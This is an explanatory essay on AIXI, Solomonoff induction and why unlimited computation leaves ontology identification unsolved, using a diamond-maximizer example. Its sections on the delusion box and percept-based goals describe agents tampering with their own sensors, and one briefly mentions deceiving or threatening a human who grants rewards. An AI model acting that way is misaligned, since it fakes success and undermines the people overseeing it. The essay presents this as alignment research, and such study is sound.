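# Why unbounded computation leaves ontology identification unsolved

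## What are Solomonoff induction, AIXI and ontology identification?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It predicts the next item in a stream of data by using every computer program that could have produced the stream so far, and it gives shorter programs more weight. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an imaginary agent that uses the same method to choose actions. Both need more computing power than any real machine could have, and theorists use them to describe ideal prediction and planning. Ontology identification is the problem of finding, inside an agent's own model of the world, the things its designers want it to care about. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

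Whether an agent that predicts everything predictable has also solved this problem depends on what a prediction consists of in these theories.

### Hypotheses as programs

In each cycle of interaction with the world, the agent sends out an action and then receives a percept, which is one item of input, such as a camera bit, and may include a numerical reward. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A hypothesis is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs predictions of its percepts. Only the output matters, so a hypothesis about what the camera will show can simulate a whole room atom by atom or work from a long list of stored answers.

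Suppose an agent can press a button or leave it alone, and its camera delivers one bit per cycle, 1 for light and 0 for dark. Here are three programs, with lengths invented for the example. Each program's weight is 2 to the power of minus its length, and the last column gives its share of the three programs' total weight.

| Program | Prediction | Length | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always light | 3 bits | 1/8 | 4/7 |
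| B | Light only in a cycle with a press | 4 bits | 1/16 | 2/7 |
| C | Each press switches a lamp, which starts off | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/7 |

In the first cycle, the agent presses the button and the camera shows light. All three programs predicted this, so their weights don't change. In the second cycle, the agent doesn't press the button. A and C predict light and B predicts dark, so the agent gives light a probability of 4/7 + 1/7 = 5/7. The camera shows light. B was wrong, so its weight drops to zero. A and C keep their weights of 1/8 and 1/32, so their shares of the total become 4/5 and 1/5. If the agent presses the button again, A predicts light and C predicts dark. If the camera then shows dark, the weight of A, the shortest program, also drops to zero, and C, which began with 1/7 of the total weight, has all of it.

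This is Bayesian updating in its simplest form, because each program either predicts a percept with certainty or rules it out. For hypotheses that give probabilities instead, *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) states the general rule, which is to multiply each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to what happened, then rescale the weights so that they add up to one. In the deterministic case, the remaining programs keep their original weight ratios, so A still had four times the weight of C after B was ruled out.

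The full theory uses all programs rather than three, and it derives the weights from a picture of coin tossing. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and feed it with bits from a fair coin. The chance that the first tosses spell out one particular program of ℓ bits is $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves it. Solomonoff's universal prior is this weighting of all programs. For a plain stream of data without actions, Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes the probability of a string $x$ as

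$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is the machine, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$, and the sum runs over the programs whose output starts with $x$ (leaving out programs with superfluous bits at the end). Lengths depend on the choice of machine, but moving from one universal machine to another changes the length of the shortest program for any data by no more than a fixed number of bits.

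The method predicts well because its errors are limited. Suppose that some 1,000-bit program produces the data. That program never makes a mistake, so the total weight behind the true history never falls below $2^{-1000}$. Each time the predictor gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, that total at least halves, so this can happen at most 1,000 times, however long the data. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* contains a bound of this kind and Solomonoff's more general result for random sources. Hutter concludes there that sequence prediction is a solved problem if one ignores the computation required. Sterkenburg has doubts about the word "universal". The guarantee covers only data from computable sources, which is itself an assumption about the world, and no predictor that meets it for all such sources can be computable.

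### From prediction to action

Prediction alone gives the agent no reason to press the button or leave it alone. AIXI adds a goal in the form of a reward, a number included in each percept. The agent picks the action with the highest expected total reward between now and some last cycle.

In the lamp example, two cycles have passed and two remain, with A at 4/5 and C at 1/5. The reward is now 1 for dark and 0 for light, so each program has to output the reward as well as the camera bit. The Alignment Forum post *intuitive explanation of aixi* solves a similar puzzle by working backwards from the end of a decision tree, and the same method works here.

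If the agent presses in the third cycle, the camera shows light with probability 4/5. This rules out C, and under A no later action brings any reward. With probability 1/5 the camera shows dark and the agent receives 1. This rules out A, and the agent can receive another 1 in the fourth cycle by not pressing. The expected total is 1/5 × 2 = 2/5. If the agent waits in the third cycle, it receives no reward and can't rule out either program, because both predict light. The best it can then do is press in the fourth cycle, for an expected reward of 1/5. Pressing in the third cycle is better because, if C is right, the agent gets two dark cycles instead of one.

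The calculation averages over percepts, which the agent does not control, and maximizes over actions, which it does. It has to alternate between the two in order of time, since in general the best action in a later cycle can depend on the percepts that came before it. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the same procedure for all programs at once, in what he calls a one-line version of AIXI:

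$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from right to left.

- $q$ is a program that models the environment, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $U$ is the universal machine that runs it.
- The condition under the last sum picks out the programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, output exactly the observations $o_1$ to $o_m$ and the rewards $r_1$ to $r_m$. These cover the real history up to now and one imagined future. A program that the history has contradicted fails the condition and contributes nothing, which is how elimination enters the formula.
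- $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ is the total reward in that imagined future, from the present cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$.
- Each $\sum_{o\,r}$ adds up the possible percepts of one cycle, and each $\max_a$ selects the best action in one cycle. The dots stand for the cycles between $k$ and $m$.
- $\arg\max$ returns the action that achieves the maximum, rather than the value of the maximum. That action is $a_k$, the agent's next move.

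The weights in the formula do not add up to one. Dividing by their total would scale the value of every option by the same factor and not change the choice, so Hutter omits the division.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) states the same idea more compactly. It combines a class of possible environments into a single mixture environment. The probability of a series of percepts in the mixture, given the agent's actions, is the sum of the probabilities that each environment gives the series, multiplied by that environment's prior weight. AIXI is the optimal policy in this mixture, where a policy is a rule that maps histories to actions. If the weights come from the universal prior, this is the agent in Hutter's formula.

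Nobody can run AIXI, and Hutter, its author, describes it as a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm. Yudkowsky (2015), in a short introduction for alignment researchers, compares it to the perfect rolling sphere in physics exercises, an unrealistic case that one has to understand before the complicated ones. Researchers still use it this way. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, places "Universal AI", the theory around AIXI, at the far end of a scale of machine intelligence, with human-level systems near the beginning.

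The proven results about AIXI are weaker than its reputation suggests. Hutter shows that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. He also notes that no agent that acts can have guarantees as strong as those for pure prediction. These limits matter little for ontology identification, where we can assume that AIXI predicts as well as its admirers claim.

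### Two kinds of unlimited computing power

"Unbounded computation" means computing power far beyond anything physical, and the phrase covers two different cases.

AIXI belongs to the stronger case because some programs run forever without producing the next percept, and no ordinary program can work out in general which ones do. A machine that could answer such questions is a hypercomputer. Arbital's *Hypercomputer*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many articles on alignment, describes it as an imaginary artifact that our universe is exceptionally unlikely to contain. An ordinary computer can still approach AIXI's choice. Hutter calls AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that a program can keep revising its answer and will eventually settle on the right one, but no step of the calculation shows that it has done so.

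The weaker case is a computer that is finite but too large for any universe like ours, which is all that AIXI-tl, a cut-down version of AIXI, needs. AIXI-tl considers programs of at most about $l$ bits and stops each one after time $t$. There are finitely many such programs and none can run forever, so an ordinary computer could in principle go through them all. Hutter gives the computing time as of the order of $t\cdot 2^l$. At $l = 333$ bits, or about 42 characters of text, the factor $2^l$ exceeds $10^{100}$, which Arbital's *Unphysically large finite computer* offers as a guess at how many computations someone clever might get out of this universe.

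Descriptions of AIXI-tl differ in what they limit. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* and Yudkowsky limit the hypotheses, as in the paragraph above. Hutter limits the rival agents, claiming that AIXI-tl is, in a sense he makes precise, more intelligent than any other agent with a program of length $l$ and a running time of $t$. Here, "AIXI-tl" will mean the agent with limits on its hypotheses, because those limits are the relevant ones for questions about what an agent's model contains.

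For many purposes the two cases are interchangeable, since no one will ever build either machine. The finite one avoids some mathematical traps that come with infinity. Since AIXI-tl uses only the finite machine, any trouble it has with ontology cannot come from the strangeness of hypercomputers.

### Ontology and its identification

Alignment researchers use "ontology" to mean the kinds of things and states that a model uses to represent the world. A chess program's ontology has pieces and squares. A weather model's ontology may have cells of air, each with a temperature and a pressure, but no entry for "storm". A meteorologist can still find a storm in the model's numbers, because people built the model and know what the numbers stand for. Finding the storm is a small case of ontology identification.

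AIXI offers no such help. Each program that fits the history is one of its models, and no person wrote any of them. In his 2012 survey, Hutter discusses knowledge as one of the traits of intelligence and writes, "Any ontology is implicit in these programs." If the programs contain anything like a storm or a lamp, it is somewhere in their working memory, in whatever form makes the program short.

The standard example of something to find is diamond, which seems easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Arbital distinguishes two ways the designers of an agent could be ignorant, even if the agent's only task is to make diamonds.

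One is the unknown substrate, meaning that the designers may not know what the world ultimately consists of, and so may not know what a diamond really is. They can say that a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons and that a proton consists of quarks, but they cannot guarantee that quarks have no smaller parts. If an agent discovers smaller parts, a definition in terms of the smallest parts known today may refer to nothing in the agent's model.

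The other is the unknown representation, where the designers know exactly what a diamond is but still cannot find one in the agent's model. In the lamp example, Program C might store a single bit and flip it at every press, while another program might count the presses and output 1 whenever the count is odd. Both make the same predictions, and the designers know what it means for a lamp to be on. But a rule that reads the stored number as the lamp's state, with 1 for on and 0 for off, works for the flipping program and fails for the counting one, which stores a 7 after seven presses. A person can read programs this small and adjust the rule, but that would be much harder with a program that accounts for years of camera input.

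Either kind of ignorance can occur without the other. A physicist with a complete theory of matter would still not know where an unfamiliar program represents carbon. An engineer who could read every variable in the agent's model might find quantum fields where she expected atoms, and would then have to decide which patterns in the fields count as diamond. According to Arbital, the representation will probably cause trouble earlier in practice, because an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

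In 2003, Hutter observed that unlimited computing power would not make AI trivial. It would make perfect chess trivial, because the rules define winning, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those tasks are hard even to define. AIXI is his proposed definition, and it leaves the content of the task to the reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops a version of AIXI for more general utility functions, which score outcomes without relying on a reward signal, but its agents still interact with their environment only through actions and percepts. Someone who wants a lamp to be off, and not merely a camera that reports darkness, has a goal about the world beyond the camera. What is still missing before anyone can give that goal to an agent with unlimited computing power?

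## What is missing when AIXI is told to make diamonds?

Diamond is a good test because a goal about diamonds concerns the world beyond the camera but can be stated in one sentence. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) posed the problem of describing a program that, given as much computing power as we like, would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could. A complete description would be enough, without building the computer, but Yudkowsky called finding one a difficult and open problem.

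### Why diamond?

Yudkowsky turns the usual definition of diamond into a score by adding up the time each carbon atom spends bonded to exactly four others, so a stone that lasts two years counts twice as much as the same stone lasting one. Even this definition was wrong in an early version of the page, which specified three bonds, as in graphite, until a reader corrected it in a comment.

Yudkowsky chose a simple goal to separate the difficulty of describing what we value from the difficulty of giving an agent any goal at all. Human values are complicated, and anyone who tries to write them down will probably leave something out, so an agent might find an arrangement that fits the wording but that nobody wanted. A definition of diamond has little to leave out, and whatever fits a correct definition is diamond. If designers still can't give an agent this goal, the complexity of human values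 can't fully explain the failure.

The problem has other difficulties. A diamond maximizer on a physical computer would have to understand that an anvil dropped on the computer would stop it from making diamonds. It would also have to keep its goal when it changed its own code or built other machines to help. It might meet agents that can predict its choices, a situation that ordinary decision theory handles badly. Yudkowsky removes these difficulties in a simpler version, the "unreflective" diamond maximizer. It runs on a hypercomputer outside the world, exchanges only actions and percepts with the world, and never meets an agent that predicts what it will do. He thinks ontology identification is plausibly the main difficulty that remains.

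Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted in a comment that the diamond example was much easier than the problem people care about. In a later discussion on Arbital, he argued that people who use the example are tempted to write out a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it, which he regards as a dead end. He would rather have the agent learn from its percepts what a word such as "diamond" refers to. But nobody has to write out a model of the world to try modifying AIXI, because AIXI finds its own models. Trying to modify AIXI is therefore a fair test of what is missing, whichever approach someone later uses to supply it.

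### Where the attempt stops

The obvious way to give AIXI this goal is to replace the sum of rewards in its formula, $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$, with something about diamonds.

At that point in the formula, the actions and percepts of the real past and of one imagined future are available. Together they make up a history $h$, so any function $u(h)$ could go there. Heinisch proposed this replacement in the 2012 post *Universal agents and utility functions*. Maximizing reward is then the special case in which $u(h)$ adds up the rewards in $h$. Heinisch wanted to tie the agent to patterns in its environment instead of a number on a screen, and wrote that "we can just define" a suitable function. Later in the post, Heinisch admitted that defining one raises the really hard question of how to recognize and describe the patterns that people value.

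AIXI's definition doesn't include the number of diamonds. If the agent has a webcam, its history contains bits that the designers know came from the webcam. Each program predicts these same bits, so the designers understand its output too. According to Arbital, the difficulty is in the program's internal representation, which is unknown. Even if a program models the room accurately down to the atom, the designers don't know how to count the diamonds that the model would contain after the agent's next action.

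A goal about diamonds needs a function $u(s)$ of the state of the world, $s$, but AIXI never receives $s$. It has a collection of programs that fit the history, and each program $q$ reaches some internal state $z$ when it runs on AIXI's actions. To make diamonds, AIXI would therefore need a reading rule, a function $d(q,z)$ that takes a program and its internal state and returns the number of diamonds.

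Given a reading rule, the rest of the change is easy. Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, worked out where a function of this kind has to go. In the notation used here, and counting only the diamonds that exist after the last cycle, the result is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1\ldots o_m} d(q,z)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

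Each program contributes its weight multiplied by its own diamond count. In Hutter's formula, the rewards can go in front of the last sum because all the programs in that sum predict the same rewards. The diamond count has to go inside the sum because two programs can predict the same percepts and still contain different numbers of diamonds. Mennen's function takes the program and the actions instead of the program and its state, but this is equivalent because the program and the actions determine the state.

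Mennen expects that this agent would not tamper with its own inputs, since false inputs would not increase the diamond count. According to the post, the function $d$ only has to compute everything that happens in the program and decide how desirable it is. But nobody can write this function. AIXI's formalism supplies the programs, their weights and their outputs, but not $d$. A rule for one well-documented program would not be enough. The formula needs a rule that works for every program, or at least for those that end up with most of the weight, and the designers can't know beforehand which ones those will be.

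### A diamond and a picture of one

Suppose an agent has a camera above an empty table. It can make a diamond and lay it on the table, or put a photograph of a diamond in front of the lens. The photograph is so good that the camera outputs the same bits in both cases. To keep uncertainty out of the example, suppose also that the agent is sure of a single program, which faithfully simulates the room.

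The program predicts the same percepts after either action. Any utility function that depends only on percepts therefore gives both actions the same score, so the agent is indifferent between them. Part of the program's memory represents carbon atoms in a crystal after one action and ink on paper after the other, but the utility function has no access to that memory.

If the photograph takes even slightly less effort than the diamond, the agent is no longer indifferent and prefers the photograph. Suppose the agent runs for 100 cycles and scores one point for each cycle in which the camera shows a diamond. If the diamond takes ten cycles to make and the photograph takes one, the agent scores 90 points with the diamond and 99 with the photograph. A more capable agent would have more thorough ways to control what the camera shows. In Arbital's example, the agent builds a second machine that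 seizes control of the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds.

The history contains actions as well as percepts, so the designers could give one point for making a diamond and none for holding up a photograph. That works in this example only because the description of each action includes its result. AIXI's actual output is a string of motor commands. The same string makes a diamond if there is carbon in the press and makes nothing if the press is empty, so a fixed score for the string would be right in one world and wrong in the other. The designers also could not score the strings one at a time, because with ten possible commands per cycle, there are $10^{100}$ possible strings for 100 cycles.

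They might instead penalize only actions that look like tampering with the camera. Mennen agrees that this would help a little, but argues that the agent would exploit any flaw in the instructions, so the instructions would have to be perfect.

To score a string of commands correctly, the utility function has to work out which world the agent is in and what the commands do there. It could do this from the history, by weighing the programs that fit and counting the diamonds in each:

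$$u(h)=\sum_{q}P(q\mid h)\,d(q,z)$$

Here $P(q\mid h)$ is program $q$'s share of the weight after history $h$. The result is a function of the history, and it would distinguish the diamond from the photograph because the two actions lead the program to different internal states. A utility function over histories can therefore express a goal about the world, if it takes actions into account. Including the actions lets the formula use a reading rule, $d$, but the designers still have to find that rule.

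### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) generalized the photograph trick. It splits the agent's environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box", which stands for any means the agent has of altering its own inputs. Observations from the inner environment pass through the box before they reach the agent. Every action has two parts, a command to the inner environment and a short program for the box to run. At the start, the box leaves the observations unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that there is a box, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to think one likely.

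They then consider four agents, all modelled on AIXI, that differ in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it scores | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its latest observation | Yes, to set the reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to show itself those observations |
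| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to feed itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible | Not consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, the argument takes a few lines. Let $p$ be the probability that the box exists, let 1 be the highest possible reward, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward the agent expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $p$, because with probability $p$ the box exists and delivers a reward of 1. Not using it is worth at most $p\,\bar r+(1-p)$, even if we generously assume a perfect reward in every world without a box. The first quantity is larger as soon as

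$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will therefore use the box by the time it is more than two-thirds sure the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent needs far less confidence that the box exists, because the value of its goal halves with every cycle of delay. Suppose the goal is to see a diamond, which takes ten cycles with a press and one with the box. Using the press is worth $1/2^{10}$, and using the box is worth $1/2$ if the box exists. The agent will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above $1/2^{9}$, or about 0.2%.

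The knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone, since it can't learn anything about the inner environment from observations it has programmed itself. But it isn't a template for a diamond maximizer, because it avoids the box when its aim is information. Replacing that aim with a score for diamond sightings would produce the goal-seeking agent again.

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems with full proofs, but this seems a minor weakness because the central idea is simple. Hibbard (2011) observes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments work for any way of assigning probabilities to histories. Better prediction therefore offers no protection, and if there is a box, better prediction makes the agent more certain of it. More sensors don't help within this model either, because the box can alter all their input,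 and faking ten views is no harder than faking one. For a weak agent outside the model, extra sensors might well make a convincing fake harder to produce than a diamond.

Hibbard proposes calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment, then scores the states of that model. This is close to the formula for $u(h)$ above, but with the most probable model in place of the whole collection of programs. In his first example, the environment has three true-or-false variables. The agent can observe two of them, and it scores a point whenever its action matches the third. The variables follow a regular cycle, but a random slip disturbs it in 1% of steps, so the agent has to keep watching the two visible variables to track the hidden one. The agent could overwrite what it sees, as with a delusion box, but it doesn't, because this would make its estimate of the hidden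 variable worse and lower its expected score.

The goal in this example is a simple analogue of the diamond goal because it concerns something the agent never sees. It works because Hibbard specifies how to find the target in the model the agent learns. His utility function describes the target as the environment variable that the agent does not observe, and the learned model has exactly one such variable. The model is also written in a simple language that Hibbard fixed in advance, rather than as an arbitrary program. For richer environments, he imagines a goal such as keeping a man called John Smith healthy, and he assumes that there will be algorithms to find John Smith and his health in the learned model. He accepts that a description might match nothing or several things, and that designers who know nothing about the environment cannot define this kind of utility function.

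Hibbard's examples suggest, but do not prove in general, that an agent that maximizes something need not deceive itself. An agent with a rule for reading utility from its model of an uncertain world has a reason to keep its observations accurate, but its designers still have to find that rule.

### A wider class of goals

The most general version of AIXI's goal appears in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which Cole Wyeth and Hutter updated in December 2025. It replaces the reward sum with a wide class of utility functions. Safety is one of their motives. They cite an argument that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards the creators gave it, and they want users to be able to specify the utility function separately from the rest of the agent.

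Wyeth and Hutter's utility function assigns a number to every history, including endless ones, and the agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility. The main condition is that the function must be continuous, meaning roughly that two histories have almost the same utility if they agree for long enough. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose a history has utility $1-1/t$ if the agent first presses a button in cycle $t$, and 0 if it never presses the button. Pressing in cycle 10 gives 0.9 and pressing in cycle 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more cycle is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets 0. They show that a best policy exists for every continuous utility function.

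Some programs also stop making predictions after a finite time. This can be interpreted as the agent's death, in which case the utility function must assign a value to a history that ends there, or it can mean that the program leaves what comes next unspecified. Wyeth and Hutter argue that the second interpretation is at least as natural, and they study a rule under which the agent assumes the worst continuation. The mathematics does not determine what the end of a program's output means, even though that is the only thing to interpret here.

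All of these utility functions take histories as input. The designers can now reward the agent for a camera image of a diamond, for a particular order of images, or for images that follow certain motor commands. They can reward it for diamonds only through a formula like the one for $u(h)$ above, which requires that they already have $d$ and that the resulting function is continuous. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth writes that he does not imagine a safe but useful utility function is easy to write down, and that the paper does not directly address that problem.

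### The case for goals about percepts

Since reading rules are so hard to find, an agent might do without one and have a goal about its percepts instead. The advantage of such a goal is that it survives any change in the agent's model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer basic and the model may not refer to them at all, so the goal no longer determines what the agent should do. An agent whose goal is a thermometer reading of 20 degrees avoids this problem, because its possible percepts are the same in every model it could adopt. De Blanc names AIXI as an agent that avoids the problem in this way.

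Another advantage of rewards is that a person can identify the diamonds. Suppose a jeweller inspects every stone the agent makes and presses a reward button only for real diamonds. The jeweller identifies diamonds in the world, so nobody has to find them in the agent's model. But the jeweller's judgement reaches the agent only as a number. Heinisch discusses an agent that receives a reward whenever a man called Bob presses a button, and points out that a sufficiently clever agent could also get the reward by threatening Bob, deceiving him or having someone else take his place.

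De Blanc makes the more general objection that people build agents because they want changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. For example, a thermometer in a cup of warm water can read 20 degrees while the room around it freezes. He would therefore put the information about the desired changes in the utility function itself rather than in an external system that the agent may try to manipulate. A proxy is good enough for many machines, such as a household thermostat, which cannot dip its own sensor in warm water. The objection matters more for more capable agents, and AIXI is the extreme case.

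De Blanc's remedy is a method for translating a goal from an old model into a new one. It assumes that programmers write the agent's first model by hand and define the goal in terms they understand, so the difficulty arises only when the agent replaces that model. AIXI's designers have no such model in which to define the goal, because AIXI begins with every program at once and they wrote none of them.

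## Why does more computation not supply the missing labels?

There is a four-premise argument against expecting the agent to find a reading rule that its designers can't write. Designers might hope it will because a machine that can run every program can also inspect every program, so with unlimited time it might work out which variables stand for diamonds.

1. More computing power brings an agent closer to ideal AIXI, because the agent can test more programs, run them for longer and compare more possible futures.
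2. Ideal AIXI uses nothing about a program except its length and its output.
3. Programs with exactly the same output can have different internal states, and two reading rules that agree about one of these programs can disagree about another.
4. Computing power can answer a question only if something settles which answer is correct, and nothing in AIXI's definition settles which reading rule is correct.

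If these premises are true, extra computing power alone does not let an agent identify which variables stand for diamonds. The first three premises are close to mathematical facts. Premise 4 is more debatable, since someone might still find a standard of correctness that the definition lacks.

### What computation buys

When a 1,000-bit program produces the data without any randomness, Solomonoff's method makes at most 1,000 errors. No predictor can avoid errors when the source is random, so for random sources the useful measure is the distance between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones. Let $y_t$ be the true probability that bit number $t$ is a 1, given the bits before it, and let $z_t$ be the probability that Solomonoff's method gives. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the squared differences have a finite expected total, however long the data. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for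 Solomonoff Prediction*, states the result as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\left[(y_t-z_t)^2\right]\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the true source and $K(\mu)$ is its complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Some versions of the bound add a constant that depends on the details of the prior.

The proof starts from the prior weight of the source $\mu$ in the universal mixture $\xi$, which is at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The probability of any data under $\xi$ is therefore at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times their probability under $\mu$, so the natural logarithm of the ratio $\mu/\xi$ never exceeds $K(\mu)\ln 2$. The expected value of this logarithm is a sum of relative entropies, one for each bit. Relative entropy is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and each term is at least $2(y_t-z_t)^2$. Adding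 up the terms and dividing by two gives the bound.

For a source of 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most ½ × 0.693 × 1,000, or about 347. If we count the squared error for both possible values of the next bit, the limit doubles to about 693. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, give the smaller constant for this larger sum, which seems to be a slip.

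If the method gives a probability of 0.6 where the truth is 0.5, the squared error is 0.01, so a limit of 347 allows about 34,700 errors of this size on average in an endless sequence. A camera that delivers 1,000 bits per second produces that many bits in about 35 seconds. The bound doesn't determine when the errors occur, but the predictions must eventually become almost perfect.

Good predictions also lead to good decisions. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, considers choices that each incur a loss between 0 and 1, depending on the next symbol. If someone who knows a 1,000-bit source expects a total loss of one million, Hutter's formula implies that someone who uses the universal prior instead expects a total loss of at most about 1.08 million.

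Computing power matters because the guarantee holds only if the mixture contains the source. An agent that can only search programs of up to 500 bits has no such guarantee for a source that needs 1,000 bits, but a more powerful agent can include that source. Extra computing power may also make a label possible where there was nothing to label before, since a very short program may lump all the contents of a room together, while a longer one may simulate the room's atoms.

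But both $y_t$ and $z_t$ are probabilities of the next bit. The bound contains no term for the difference between a program's internal state and the state of the world. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* lists several other error measures with finite limits, which also compare predictions of the next symbol or the losses that result from them. Hutter explains in his 2007 paper that the aim is to predict the next symbol well, not to identify the true environment. Leike and Hutter cite a theorem that AIXI's estimate of its future reward approaches the true value for the policy it follows. Reward is part of the percept, so this guarantee also covers only percepts.

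### Two programs that never disagree

Program P has one register, which holds 1, and outputs that register's content in every cycle. Program Q is two bits longer and has two registers, which hold 0 and 1. It outputs their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them holds 1. Both programs therefore output 1 in every cycle. Programs that make the same predictions for every history, whatever happens inside them, are *observationally equivalent*.

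Two extra bits make Q's prior weight a quarter of P's. If these are the only programs left, P has 0.8 of the total weight and Q has 0.2. Both programs give every percept a probability of 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many observations follow. Leike and Hutter use this fact in one of their proofs, where one environment copies another's predictions up to a certain observation and the two keep their original weights until then.

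Suppose the designers want to count diamonds and consider two reading rules.

| Reading rule | Diamonds in P | Diamonds in Q | Expected diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the first register | 1 | 0 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 |
| Number of registers holding 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.0 |

Someone who had seen only P could reasonably have written either rule. No observation can give the agent evidence for one rule over the other, because every percept has the same probability whichever rule is correct.

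The choice of rule can change what the agent does. Add a button that swaps Q's two registers and has no effect in P, and suppose that pressing it deducts 0.1 points from the agent's score. The output is still always 1, since swapping two bits doesn't change their exclusive-or. An agent that reads the first register will press the button, because this raises its expected score from 0.8 to 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, but an agent that counts the registers holding 1 won't, because pressing would lower its score from 1.0 to 0.9.

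Every program has equivalents like Q, however contrived Q may seem. We can change any program so that it stores each bit as its opposite and switches the bits back before using them. If the change makes the program 20 bits longer, the new program has about a millionth of the original's weight, and no data can reduce that ratio. The changed program matters little if the rule returns similar numbers for both. But if the original has almost all the weight and the rule wrongly counts a billion diamonds in the changed program, that program adds almost a thousand diamonds to the expected total. A small weight therefore keeps the error small only when the possible counts have a limit.

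Knowing which program is right would also not be enough. Suppose the designers learn that the correct program is P. The two rules in the table now agree, but a rule that counts registers holding 0 gives a count of zero diamonds. The data fit P equally well whether a 1 in its register means there is a diamond or there isn't.

A difference that never affects the percepts can still matter to a designer who wants diamonds, because a diamond counts even if it sits in a sealed vault that no camera ever films. A scientist who wants to predict observations may reasonably ignore such differences.

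### Hypotheses without internal variables

AIXI can be defined using hypotheses that have no internal variables. Its usual definition uses programs, which have registers, but these internal variables are not essential to the theory, so premise 2 can leave them out.

This definition uses semimeasures, which are functions that assign a probability to each possible beginning of the data. Unlike with ordinary probabilities, the values for a string's possible continuations can add up to less than the value for the string itself. For example, the string 1 might have a value of 1/2, and the strings 10 and 11 might have 1/8 each. The missing 1/4 is the probability that nothing follows the first 1, as happens when a program stops producing output. For an agent, the function takes the history of actions and percepts and returns the probability of the percepts given the actions.

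Leike and Hutter define AIXI using a weighted sum of all the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. Approximating from below means producing estimates that only rise towards the true value.

The change makes no difference for prediction without actions. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the priors built from programs and the priors built from semimeasures are exactly the same set. Their proof starts from the structure of programs for a universal machine, each of which consists of a code that selects a machine to imitate, followed by the input for that machine. Grouping the programs by code and adding up the weights in each group gives one semimeasure per group. They also show how to build a universal machine that matches any permitted choice of weights over semimeasures. Earlier proofs had shown only that the two kinds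 of prior agree up to a constant factor. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give both forms of AIXI's prior, which includes actions, and treat them as equal up to a constant factor.

As semimeasures, P and Q are the same function, which assigns 1 to every string of 1s and 0 to every other string. The mixture needs to contain this function only once, with the combined weight of both programs. The function has no first register, because registers belong to the programs that compute it.

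In this version of AIXI, a designer could label an action, a percept or a whole history, because these are the function's inputs, but not a state of the world behind the percepts, because the function has no such state. To label such a state, the designer has to go back to programs and decide which ones represent the function and how much weight each gets.

That decision affects the expected number of diamonds but not the predictions. If P had a share of 0.2 and Q had 0.8, the agent would still predict a 1 in every cycle with certainty, but the expected number of diamonds under the first-register rule would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. The agent's predictions therefore don't determine the expected number of diamonds, even after the designers have chosen a reading rule.

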